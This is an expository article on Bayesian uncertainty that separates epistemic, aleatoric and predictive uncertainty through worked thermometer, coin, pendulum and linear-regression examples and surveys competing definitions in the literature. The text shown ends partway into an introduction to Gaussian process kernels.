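# Epistemic, aleatoric and predictive uncertainty in Bayesian models

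## How a Bayesian model represents what it does not know

A Bayesian model describes whatever is unknown with a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. Its prediction of a measurement can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the quantity or relationship behind the measurements, as happens when there are too few data to determine it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from scatter in the measurements, which would prevent even someone who knew the relationship perfectly from predicting the next one exactly. Both contribute to predictive uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the next measurement.

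The same probability can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might put the probability at one half in both cases. Looking up the word settles its meaning (head), but studying the coin for longer doesn't make the next flip easier to predict. They also borrow an example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little confidence because she has few data. More data would probably change the 20% estimate and leave the 50% estimate about the same.

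People can often decline to decide, wait, or collect more data, and then it helps to know how much of the uncertainty more data would remove. Bayesians often argue that someone who must decide immediately can act on the overall probability and ignore where the uncertainty comes from, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that for such cases.

### The parts of the model

Each measurement has an input, x, and a result, y. The input might be a time of day, a position on a map or a photograph; for now the result is a number. Behind the measurements the model assumes a latent function f, which gives for every input the noise-free value f(x). ("Latent" means that nobody observes it directly.) What people do observe is

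y = f(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The second part means that the noise ε follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the measurement. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe this as a common starting assumption of classical statistics. They point out that standard regression uses it to find only a single best function. The output is then one number per input, with no indication of how far to trust it. A Bayesian treatment keeps a distribution over many candidate functions, which requires four ingredients.

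The prior, p(f), is the distribution over functions before any data arrive. A Gaussian process puts a distribution on functions directly. In a neural network, the function depends on the weights, so a prior over the weights amounts to a prior over functions. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one for every weight.

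The likelihood is the distribution of the observation for a given latent function. In the basic model it is p(y | f(x)) = N(f(x), σ²), where σ² is the variance of the observation noise.

The posterior is the distribution over functions after the data, D, have come in. Bayes' theorem gives it as

p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) p(f).

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate function's prior probability by the probability that function assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add to one. This shifts probability toward functions that fit the data better. The calculation can be done exactly for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise. For a neural network, the rescaling constant has no usable formula, so practitioners use approximations.

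The posterior predictive distribution is the distribution of a new observation y* at an input x*, averaged over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | f(x*)) p(f | D) df.

The integral is easier to understand as a simulation that draws a function from the posterior, evaluates it at x*, and adds a random draw of noise. Over many repetitions, each with a new function and new noise, the results follow the posterior predictive distribution.

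The same simulation can be used to measure all three uncertainties. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about f(x*), measured by the spread of values across the drawn functions before noise is added. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter of measurements around f(x*), measured by keeping one function and repeating only the noise step. In the basic model, its variance is σ². Predictive uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about the next measurement, measured by the spread of results when both steps are repeated. Kendall and Gal estimate the predictive variance of a neural network in nearly this way, by adding σ² to the variance of the network's outputs over many sampled sets of weights. If every set of weights gave the same output, the estimate would equal σ².

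Putting a probability distribution on f presupposes a view of what probability is. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) summarises the long-standing debate, in which frequentists treat probability as the long-run frequency of events and Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. The temperature of a room at noon yesterday is fixed and does not vary from one repetition to another, so it has no distribution on the frequentist view. Bayesians can still give it one, because a degree of belief can be spread over the possible values of a fixed quantity. The noise term is less contentious because it describes variation across repetitions, which both frequentists and Bayesians can model with probability.

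Some Bayesians hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a guide to estimating earthquake risk at nuclear plants and other critical sites, attributes this view to leading philosophers of probability, including Bruno de Finetti. It still uses the terms epistemic and aleatoric, because it is convenient to separate the uncertainty that new knowledge would reduce, for a given model, from the uncertainty that it would not. The calculations are the same on either view, because the prior and the noise are both probability distributions and obey the same rules.

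### A constant temperature and a noisy thermometer

In a room whose temperature stays constant, the latent function has the same value at every input, so f can stand for a single number. Suppose the prior for f is Gaussian with mean 20 °C and variance 4. Its standard deviation is then 2 degrees, which gives roughly a 95% probability that the temperature lies between 16 and 24. The thermometer's errors are independent across readings, with a variance of 1 that the model takes as known.

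After n readings y₁, …, yₙ with average ȳ, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each reading:

p(f | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ exp(−(f − 20)² / (2 × 4)) × exp(−Σ(yᵢ − f)² / (2 × 1)).

Multiply out the squares, drop every term that does not contain f (the rescaling absorbs those), and what remains is

exp(−½ [(1/4 + n) f² − 2 (20/4 + nȳ) f]).

The exponential of a quadratic of this shape is a Gaussian, and the number in front of f² inside the square brackets is one divided by its variance. Completing the square gives the mean. So

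posterior variance = 1 / (1/4 + n)

posterior mean = (20/4 + nȳ) / (1/4 + n).

Precision is one divided by the variance. Breheny writes, in lecture notes on Bayesian modelling for biostatisticians, that the posterior precision is the prior precision plus the information in the readings. Here the prior contributes 1/4 and each reading contributes 1, so the prior has a quarter of the weight of one reading. If the first reading is 22 °C, the posterior mean moves to 21.6 °C, four fifths of the way from the prior mean to the reading.

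The next reading will be y* = f + ε*, where f is the temperature and ε* is a fresh error, independent of f and of the earlier errors. Variances of independent quantities add, so the predictive variance is the posterior variance of f plus 1, the variance of the error. StatLect's *Normal distribution Bayesian estimation* derives the same formula by finding the distribution of a reading under the prior, then replacing the prior mean and variance with the posterior mean and variance.

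| Readings taken (n) | Variance of the temperature f (epistemic) | Variance of the noise (aleatoric) | Variance of the next reading (predictive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.235 | 1 | 1.235 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 |

The epistemic variance approaches zero roughly in proportion to one over the number of readings. The predictive variance falls with it but approaches 1, because the next error can't be predicted from past readings, however many there are. The first reading lowers the predictive variance from 5 to 1.8, and the next ninety-nine together lower it by only another 0.79.

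After a hundred readings, the model's 95% range for the room's temperature extends about 0.2 degrees either side of its mean, and its 95% range for the next reading extends nearly 2 degrees either side. The narrow range is useful for estimating how warm the room is, and the wide one for checking whether the thermometer has broken. A reading 1.5 degrees from the mean would not be unusual, although a true temperature that far from the mean would be almost impossible under the model.

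Budnitz and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes with a thought experiment. If analysts had thousands of years of records for a site, their epistemic uncertainty would drop to nearly nothing, but they still could not forecast the strongest shaking of the coming year. In their account, the posterior for each parameter shrinks to a spike at the exact value, while the aleatoric part of the model does not change.

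The regular pattern in the table depends on the model's assumptions, two in particular. One is that the noise variance is 1. The formula for the posterior variance uses the number of readings but not their values. If the first four readings were 15, 29, 18 and 26 °C, they would suggest a noise variance of around 40, but the epistemic variance would still be 0.235 because the model treats the noise variance as known and cannot revise it.

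The other assumption is that errors are independent. A thermometer that reads half a degree high does so every time, and averaging does not help. The model can account for this by adding an unknown constant offset to every reading, say with mean zero and variance 0.25. The readings then give information only about the sum of temperature and offset. However many there are, the variance of the temperature never falls below 1/(1/4 + 1/0.25), or 0.235, which is what four readings from a thermometer with no offset would achieve. The variance of the next reading still goes to 1, since that reading carries the same offset, so the model can predict readings as well as the noise allows while the temperature remains uncertain.

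### Outcomes that are not numbers

Variance suits temperatures because the distance between two temperatures is meaningful, but it does not suit categories, which have no such distances. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and gives one photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog. With the categories numbered 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the variance of the answer is 0.25. Swapping the numbers for dog and horse raises the variance to 1, though the prediction is the same.

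Categories therefore need a measure that depends only on the probabilities. The usual choice is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the categories. It is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. For the even odds between cat and dog, it is log 2, about 0.693 with natural logarithms, however the animals are numbered. Kendall and Gal use variance for numerical outcomes and entropy for class probabilities. Noise also takes a different form, because ε cannot be added to a category. Instead, the softmax function converts the network's outputs into probabilities, and the aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the function from inputs to outputs were known.

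Authors measure uncertainty in different ways, which is one reason to check what each means by "epistemic" and "aleatoric". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists work that defines epistemic uncertainty by variance, by information and by the density of the data, which are mathematically different quantities.

### Origin of the terms

"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatoric" from the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, as Yarin Gal notes in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his 2016 thesis. The distinction comes from the philosophy of probability. The historian Theodore Porter recalls in *On Hacking's Emergence of Probability* (Shells and Pebbles, 2016) that it bothered the philosopher Ian Hacking how rarely writers on statistics distinguished aleatory from epistemological probability. Earthquake engineers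 have used both concepts since the 1980s, and Budnitz and colleagues preferred these two words because alternatives such as "uncertainty" already had several meanings. Kendall and Gal brought the distinction into deep learning in 2017, citing *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009). In that paper, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, so the classification depends largely on the modeller's judgment.

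## What makes uncertainty reducible or irreducible

Most writers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if more data would not. Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and Hüllermeier and Waegeman organise their survey around the same test.

The thermometer in the constant room passes this test, but in that example the instrument, the inputs and the form of the model all stayed the same while the readings came in. If any of them changes, uncertainty can move from one category to the other.

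### Measuring more, or measuring better

A tossed coin is the usual example of uncertainty that no data can remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, states that no extra context or training data would let a language model do better than 50% on a fair coin. This is true if the forecaster knows only that someone is about to toss the coin. But if a high-speed camera records the coin's height, speed and spin as it leaves the hand, the result is largely a function of these inputs. A forecaster who has the recordings but hasn't worked out the function is uncertain for lack of knowledge, and data from a few thousand filmed tosses would reduce this uncertainty. Only effects that the camera misses, such as a draught or an uneven table, still count as noise.

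Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write that a die roll is random only for a model too coarse to follow the die's motion. They add that physics limits how much randomness a finer model can remove. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment at which a radioactive atom decays is random, and no extra input would make it predictable. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore includes both randomness that a finer model could resolve and randomness that no model could, and the calculations treat both alike.

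Variability that counts as aleatory in simple procedures for predicting earthquake ground shaking becomes epistemic in more sophisticated ones, as Douglas (2017) illustrates in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*.

A missing input works like the coin's unmeasured spin. If a heater is on half the time, and the room is 23 °C with it on and 19 °C with it off, someone who doesn't record the heater's state sees readings scattered around 21 °C with variance 5. The thermometer's errors still contribute 1, and the heater contributes 4. Taking more readings doesn't reduce this variance. Once they record whether the heater is on, its effect becomes part of the latent function, which now has two values to learn, and only the thermometer's errors remain as noise. At first they don't know how much the heater changes the temperature, and that uncertainty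 is epistemic. Fifty readings in each state, with the earlier prior for each temperature, would bring the variance of each down to 0.02. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that people can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by reformulating the problem with additional measured features.

A better instrument also lowers the noise, but it does so by changing which readings the model predicts. If the new thermometer has an error variance of 0.1, its next reading has an aleatoric variance of 0.1, while the old thermometer's next reading is as noisy as before. Someone who only wants to know the temperature learns it faster with the new thermometer. One reading reduces the variance of the temperature from 4 to about 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the old thermometer.

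Similarly, the average of a hundred readings has a noise variance of 0.01, so a model that predicts such averages has far less aleatoric uncertainty than one that predicts single readings. Taking more readings reduces the error in their average but not the scatter of the readings, and people who confuse the two sometimes conclude that it reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a Poisson rate, the average number of random events per unit of time. If a radioactive source produces 100 clicks a minute on average, the count in any one minute has a standard deviation of 10. After 25 minutes of counting, the estimate of the average has a standard deviation of about 2. With more counting, this error keeps shrinking, while the standard deviation of the next minute's count stays at 10. The error is epistemic because it describes what the physicist knows about the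 rate.

### An unknown starting point

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the forecast. A long-range forecast can therefore be as uncertain as a coin toss even when the equations are deterministic.

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) find that whether uncertainty about a starting state is epistemic or aleatoric depends on what the modeller takes the state to be. If the system has one definite starting state that the sensors measured imperfectly, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a better sensor would reduce it. If a person releases a pendulum by hand many times, a little differently each time, and the question is about releases in general, the variation in the starting state is aleatoric, though the same probability distribution can describe both kinds of uncertainty.

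The uncertainty in the first case is reducible, but it may not be possible to reduce it by much. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every day. A sensor a thousand times more precise then extends the useful forecast by about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Extending it by another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement. If small random disturbances also act on the system, their effects grow at the same rate, and beyond some horizon even a perfect measurement of the initial state would not help.

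Not every unknown starting state has this effect. Sale and colleagues simulate a damped pendulum from a thousand slightly different starting states. Near the resting position, the trajectories converge and the uncertainty fades without any new data. When the starting states lie on both sides of the boundary between swinging back and going over the top, the trajectories split into two groups, and a small initial uncertainty becomes uncertainty about which kind of motion will follow.

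### A question with more than one meaning

The missing input can also be in someone's head. A person who asks a chatbot "Who won the race?" has a particular race in mind, and the chatbot could find out which by asking. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, treat the intended question as an unobserved variable z behind the words x. They then split the aleatoric uncertainty given x into two parts. With entropy as the measure, and with the true probabilities known, the split is

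H(y | x) = E[H(y | z)] + (H(y | x) − E[H(y | z)]),

where E averages over the meanings z that the words allow. The first term is the residual aleatoric uncertainty, which remains after the person has explained what they meant. The term in brackets is specification uncertainty, the amount by which an explanation would reduce the entropy on average. Epistemic uncertainty, from not knowing the probabilities, is a third term on top of these.

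Suppose someone asks who wins "the race" and is equally likely to mean last Sunday's, which Ann won, or next Sunday's, in which Ann and Ben are evenly matched. The answer is Ann with probability 0.75 and Ben with probability 0.25, so the entropy is 0.562 nats. Learning which race they mean would leave an entropy of zero if it is last Sunday's and 0.693 nats if it is next Sunday's. The average of these, 0.347 nats, is the residual uncertainty, and the other 0.216 nats are the specification uncertainty. Asking "which race?" would therefore reduce the entropy by 0.216 nats on average, and only waiting until next Sunday would remove the rest.

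A record of questions and answers can't separate these two parts. If the answer is Ann three-quarters of the time, the question could be ambiguous about which settled race it means, or it could clearly refer to one race that Ann has a 75% chance of winning. Vashurin and colleagues therefore had a language model write five possible clarifications of each question. They tested how well the specification term identified incomplete questions using AUROC, the probability that a random incomplete question ranks above a random complete one (0.5 is guessing). When they deleted the key information from passages, the term scored 0.77 to 0.79 across three sets of models. Ordinary aleatoric uncertainty, calculated without clarifications, was nearly as good, at 0.74 to 0.77. On naturally ambiguous questions, the specification term scored only 0.60 to 0.67, but the ordinary measure was no better than guessing.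 The results also depend on the model that wrote the clarifications, because the estimate leaves out any meaning the model doesn't generate.

Researchers disagree about what to call the parts. Vashurin and colleagues say that two earlier papers, Hou et al. (2024) and Walha et al. (2026), treat the ambiguity as aleatoric and the uncertainty left after clarification as epistemic. In the example, the 0.347 nats from next Sunday's race would then count as a lack of knowledge, even for a forecaster who knows the runners' true chances. These labels work only when the intended question determines the answer.

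### The modeller's decision

In all these cases someone had to decide what counted as an input, what counted as an observation and what they were willing to measure. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) based their definition on the modeller's judgement. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a refined model, and aleatory (their spelling) otherwise. An engineer with a camera can therefore correctly call the uncertainty in a coin toss epistemic, while an engineer without one correctly calls it aleatory.

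The label can also change during a single analysis. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) applies Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. While the chatbot can still ask, its uncertainty about what the user wants is reducible. When it stops asking and answers, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic again if the chatbot finds another question to ask.

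The modeller chooses the set-up, but once it is fixed, mislabelling the uncertainty leads to wrong answers. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen explain that this is because epistemic uncertainty makes separate events depend on one another. After one reading in the constant room, the temperature has variance 0.8 and each new reading adds independent noise of variance 1. All future readings share the same unknown temperature, so if one is higher than expected, the others probably will be too. The average of the next hundred readings therefore has a predictive variance of 0.8 + 0.01, or 0.81. An analyst who treated the whole 1.8 as independent noise would get the right variance for any single reading, but would calculate 0.018 for the average and underestimate its typical forecast error by a factor of about seven. Similarly, a hundred beams made from one batch of steel share the batch's unknown average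 strength, and an analyst who mistakes that uncertainty for independent scatter will underestimate the chance that many fail together.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, update the engineering advice but distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty differently. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. From Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen they take the advice that engineers must be very clear about their assumptions. Their example is the wind load on a building. Wind varies by nature, but engineers learn its statistics from records, so their model of this aleatory variation also has epistemic uncertainty.

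Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If these four numbers are exact, the probability of failure is 0.27%. If each is uncertain by about 20%, the probability of failure is itself uncertain, with an average of 2.2% and a 95% range from almost zero to 16%. They then add five measurements each of strength and load. The standard deviation of the failure probability divided by its average falls from 2.17 to 0.81, which they report as a 63% reduction in relative epistemic uncertainty. But the 95% range becomes wider in absolute terms, running from 0.4% to 24%. The measured strengths were lower and the loads higher than the prior had suggested, so larger failure probabilities became plausible. Whether data reduced an uncertainty can therefore depend on how the analyst measures it, even when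 everyone agrees that the uncertainty is epistemic.

Several recent papers accept that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the set-up, and ask authors to state theirs. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. It also describes a similar defence of the two categories, in which what counts as reducible depends on whether the set-up allows more data, more input features or, most controversially, a richer class of models.

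### Error from a model that is too simple

Suppose the true relationship is y = x² plus noise with variance 0.01, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and someone fits a straight line. With unlimited data, the best line is flat, at a height of one third. Its average squared error is 4/45 + 0.01, or about 0.099, and nine tenths of that comes from the line being the wrong shape. More data will not reduce that part of the error, but a model that allows curves would reduce the total to 0.01.

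Kirchhof and colleagues describe two positions on the 0.089 that the curve would remove. The first defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class would still make after infinite data. The 0.089 is then aleatoric, because no straight line can remove it. This position also fits a rule that some researchers treat as an axiom, that epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample grows without limit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take the second position, that the 0.089 is epistemic because choosing a stronger class of models can also reduce uncertainty. On this view, the aleatoric part is only what no model could predict from x.

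The second position is closer to what people usually mean by noise. At x = 0, nearly all repeated measurements would fall within 0.2 of zero, while the line predicts 0.33. The error is too large to be scatter in the measurements, and anyone who knew the true function would avoid it. But the second position gives up the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce, since no amount of data removes this error. It is also awkward for a Bayesian model made only of straight lines, because the posterior settles on the flat line and the calculated epistemic variance goes to zero while the error remains.

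Haußmann and colleagues agree with Hüllermeier and Waegeman and include the problem in a longer list of reasons a trained model can be wrong: the training procedure was unstable, there were too few data, the class of models was too narrow, or the new cases differ from the training cases. They call all four epistemic. Collecting more data of the same kind directly remedies only the shortage of data. The others need better optimisation, a wider class of models, or data from the new setting.

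Another solution is to use more than two categories. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) keeps "epistemic" for unknown quantities inside the analyst's framework and uses "ontological" for doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. Sale and colleagues call this doubt structural uncertainty and count it as epistemic, but note that no single model can resolve it from within. A third name at least stops people from mistaking the line's 0.089 for noise or a shortage of data.

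### Competing definitions

The disagreement goes beyond models that are too simple. Kirchhof and colleagues list nine ways in which researchers use "epistemic" and "aleatoric", and show with a simple example that some contradict each other. A learner estimates the probability θ that an outcome is 1 rather than 0. After training, its posterior assigns probability 1/2 to θ = 0 and 1/2 to θ = 1. Either value would make the outcome certain, but which value is correct remains unknown.

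| What "epistemic uncertainty" measures | Its level when only θ = 0 and θ = 1 remain |
|---|---|
| How many values of θ are still plausible | Close to the minimum |
| How much the plausible values disagree about the outcome | The maximum |
| How far the input lies from the training data | Depends on where the training data were |
| Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty | The maximum, since the aleatoric part is zero |

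Most work on categorical outcomes uses the second measure, in the form of mutual information, which is the expected reduction in the outcome's entropy from learning θ. In the example, it equals log 2. The first measure suits someone who is trying to identify θ and has excluded nearly every candidate, but it would be misleadingly low for someone who must predict the outcome.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers want to measure, which includes the total uncertainty, how it would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how scattered the data are. Its replacement, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* summarises it, starts from the loss a decision-maker expects from their best available action. The reducible part is how much they expect that loss to fall after seeing future data,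 so they must specify how the data will be collected and how they will update on it.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The proof uses a model with two possible inputs, X = 0 and X = 1.

A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0 every observation is a fair coin flip, whatever J is. At X = 1 the observation equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and the task is to predict an observation at X = 1.

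The training data carry no information about J. Any sequence of n observations at X = 0 has probability (1/2)ⁿ if J is 0 and the same probability if J is 1. Bayes' theorem therefore gives

p(J = 1 | data) = ½ (½)ⁿ / [½ (½)ⁿ + ½ (½)ⁿ] = ½,

which is the prior. After ten observations or ten million, the prediction at X = 1 is even odds, with an entropy of log 2. Someone who knew J would predict the observation with certainty, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the mutual information between J and the answer is log 2 at every sample size. A single observation at X = 1 then reveals J, and the uncertainty drops to zero.

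Young's inconsistency theorem follows from this example. If epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, then all the uncertainty in the example is epistemic. But if epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data, then the example has none and all its uncertainty must be aleatoric, so no classification can satisfy both definitions.

The example is extreme because it has no training data from X = 1. If even a small fraction of the data came from there, enough data would reveal J and the contradiction would disappear, but Young shows that this could take a long time. Suppose the observation at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty then starts at 0.368 nats, and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.325 nats. If one training observation in ten thousand comes from X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty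 remains, on average, after 7,800 observations. Ten observations taken deliberately at X = 1 would reduce the epistemic uncertainty to less than 0.01 nats on average.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source. Young defines the parts with entropy, but the same division works for variances, and the thermometer with an unknown constant offset is an everyday case. Suppose that all the readings so far come from that thermometer, and the task is to predict a reading from a second one, which has the same noise but no offset. Before any readings, the predictive variance is 5, and it divides like this:

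| Part | Variance | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 1 | Nothing, within this model |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | 3.765 | More readings from the first thermometer |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | 0.235 | Readings from the second thermometer |

No one could tell from a single figure of 4 for the epistemic variance when to switch from the first thermometer to the second. This matters in active learning, where a system chooses its own training data. The system may keep requesting more samples from the usual source for its most uncertain cases, which in Young's example would never help. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero while the true value stays positive.

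Young also shows that more data of the same kind can increase epistemic uncertainty. The simplest example uses two independent fair bits, J and the outcome to be predicted. Knowing J doesn't help predict the outcome, so the mutual information between them, which is the epistemic uncertainty, is zero, and all log 2 of the outcome's uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal. Now anyone who knew J could work out the outcome, so the mutual information is log 2 and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The outcome is as hard to predict as before, but all of its uncertainty is now epistemic.

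Young finds a smaller effect with ordinary data instead of a special sensor. The model is a Gaussian process with two versions, which are identical between −3 and 3, where all the data lie. Outside that range, one version allows larger swings than the other. The data can't show which version is right, but they sharpen each version's prediction just outside the range, at x = 4. The sharper predictions are easier to tell apart, so an observation at x = 4 would give more information about which version is right. The mutual information between the version and that observation rises from 0.0115 nats with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32, increasing at every step Young tested.

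This result is narrower than "more data can increase epistemic uncertainty" suggests. Young's measure includes only uncertainty about which version is right. Uncertainty about the function within each version is in the other term, with the noise, although most people would call it epistemic too. If the unknown is the whole function f, the epistemic uncertainty is the total entropy minus the fixed entropy of the noise. New data can't raise the total on average, so they can't raise the epistemic uncertainty on average either. This limitation doesn't apply to the two-input example, where J is everything the model doesn't know.

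Young expects most practitioners to answer that they never meant the definition literally. By "reducible" they mean reducible in principle, by some data, and one observation at X = 1 counts. This reply is reasonable and removes the contradiction. But practitioners who give it accept Young's main point, that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying which data they are allowed to collect. They also give up a common check on new methods, showing that a model's epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows. Young argues that this check, like active learning from a single source, relies on the literal definition whether or not its users would defend it. At least one popular method, deep evidential regression (Amini and colleagues, 2020), builds this decrease into its formula.

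"Some data" must also be limited to observations of other cases, not new measurements of the case the model is about to predict. Otherwise a film of the coin leaving the hand would count as data, and uncertainty about the toss would be epistemic too.

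## Epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the function

In the constant room, the latent function was a single number, and its posterior variance measured the epistemic uncertainty. A function that changes with its input has a separate posterior variance at every input x, often small near the data and larger elsewhere. This function-space variance is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in regression, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses it.

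Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise have exact formulas for the variance of the function. The formulas take the noise variance σ² as known, although in practice people usually have to estimate it.

### A straight line with uncertain weights

In Bayesian linear regression, the function is a weighted sum of features of the input,

f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw,

where φ(x) is the list of features and w is the list of unknown weights. For a straight line the features are 1 and x, so f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with w₁ the intercept and w₂ the slope. Adding x² as a third feature allows curves, but statisticians still call the model linear because each weight only multiplies a feature.

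Suppose the prior for the weights is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σₚ. Completing the square, as for the thermometer, gives a Gaussian posterior with covariance

Σ = (Σₚ⁻¹ + ΦΦᵀ/σ²)⁻¹,

where each column of Φ holds the features of one training input. This is the thermometer's rule in matrix form, with the precision of the data added to the precision of the prior.

At any given x, the value f(x) is a fixed combination of the uncertain weights. If w̄ is the posterior mean of the weights, then

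Var[f(x)] = E[(φ(x)ᵀ(w − w̄))²] = φ(x)ᵀ E[(w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ] φ(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

For example, let the intercept and slope have independent priors with variance 1, let the noise variance be 0.1, and take one measurement at each of x = 1, 2 and 3. The posterior variance is 0.183 for the intercept and 0.040 for the slope, and their covariance is −0.078. The variance of the line at x is then

0.1829 − 0.1556x + 0.0402x².

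Epistemic uncertainty is lowest near the middle of the data, at 0.032 for x = 2. It is 0.183 at x = 0 and 2.65 at x = 10, because an error in the slope has a larger effect further from the middle of the data. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), describes this growth as expected for a linear model.

### Different weights, same function

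The variances of the weights are a poor guide to the uncertainty of predictions. In the example, a line with a higher intercept must have a lower slope to pass near the same three points, so the covariance is negative. Ignoring the covariance and adding up the two weights' contributions would give a variance of 0.344 at x = 2, more than ten times the correct figure.

The weight variances also depend on how the analyst writes the model. If the analyst measures the input from 2 instead of 0, the intercept becomes the height of the line at the old x = 2, and its variance drops from 0.183 to 0.032. The lines, their probabilities and every prediction stay the same.

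Some models have weights that no data could determine. Suppose f(x) = (a + b)x, where a and b have independent priors with variance 1. Measurements of f give information about the sum a + b but none about the difference a − b, which keeps its prior variance of 2. With unlimited data, the variance of the function falls to zero everywhere, but a and b each still have a variance of 0.5. An analyst who measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the weights would wrongly conclude that half of it remained.

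Neural networks have many redundancies of this kind. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tiny network, f(x) = w₁ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all give 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. In general, dividing w₁ by any positive number and multiplying w₂ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes a network's weight space as divided into classes, each containing all the weight settings that produce the same function.

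The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) distinguishes weights that give the same function everywhere from weights that agree only at the training inputs. If the only measurement of a straight line is at x = 2, raising the intercept by 2 and lowering the slope by 1 doesn't affect the fit, but it changes the prediction at x = 0. The uncertainty in this direction is therefore real epistemic uncertainty. Roy and colleagues show that when they approximate a network by a function linear in its weights, all the posterior spread in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged comes from the prior. Some of that spread may be harmless, like the spread in a − b, and some may greatly affect predictions at new inputs. The variance of f(x) includes the spread exactly when it affects the prediction at x.

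### From weights to a kernel

The prior on the weights implies a prior covariance between the function's values at any two inputs, x and x′:

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀΣₚφ(x′).

For the straight line with prior variances of 1, k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. The function k is the kernel, and once we have it, we no longer need the weights. Rasmussen and Williams call the two approaches the weight-space view and the function-space view, and show that they give identical results.

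A modeller who works in function space can choose the kernel directly. A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, here the values of f, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel gives their covariances, and for simplicity their prior mean is often zero. One common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

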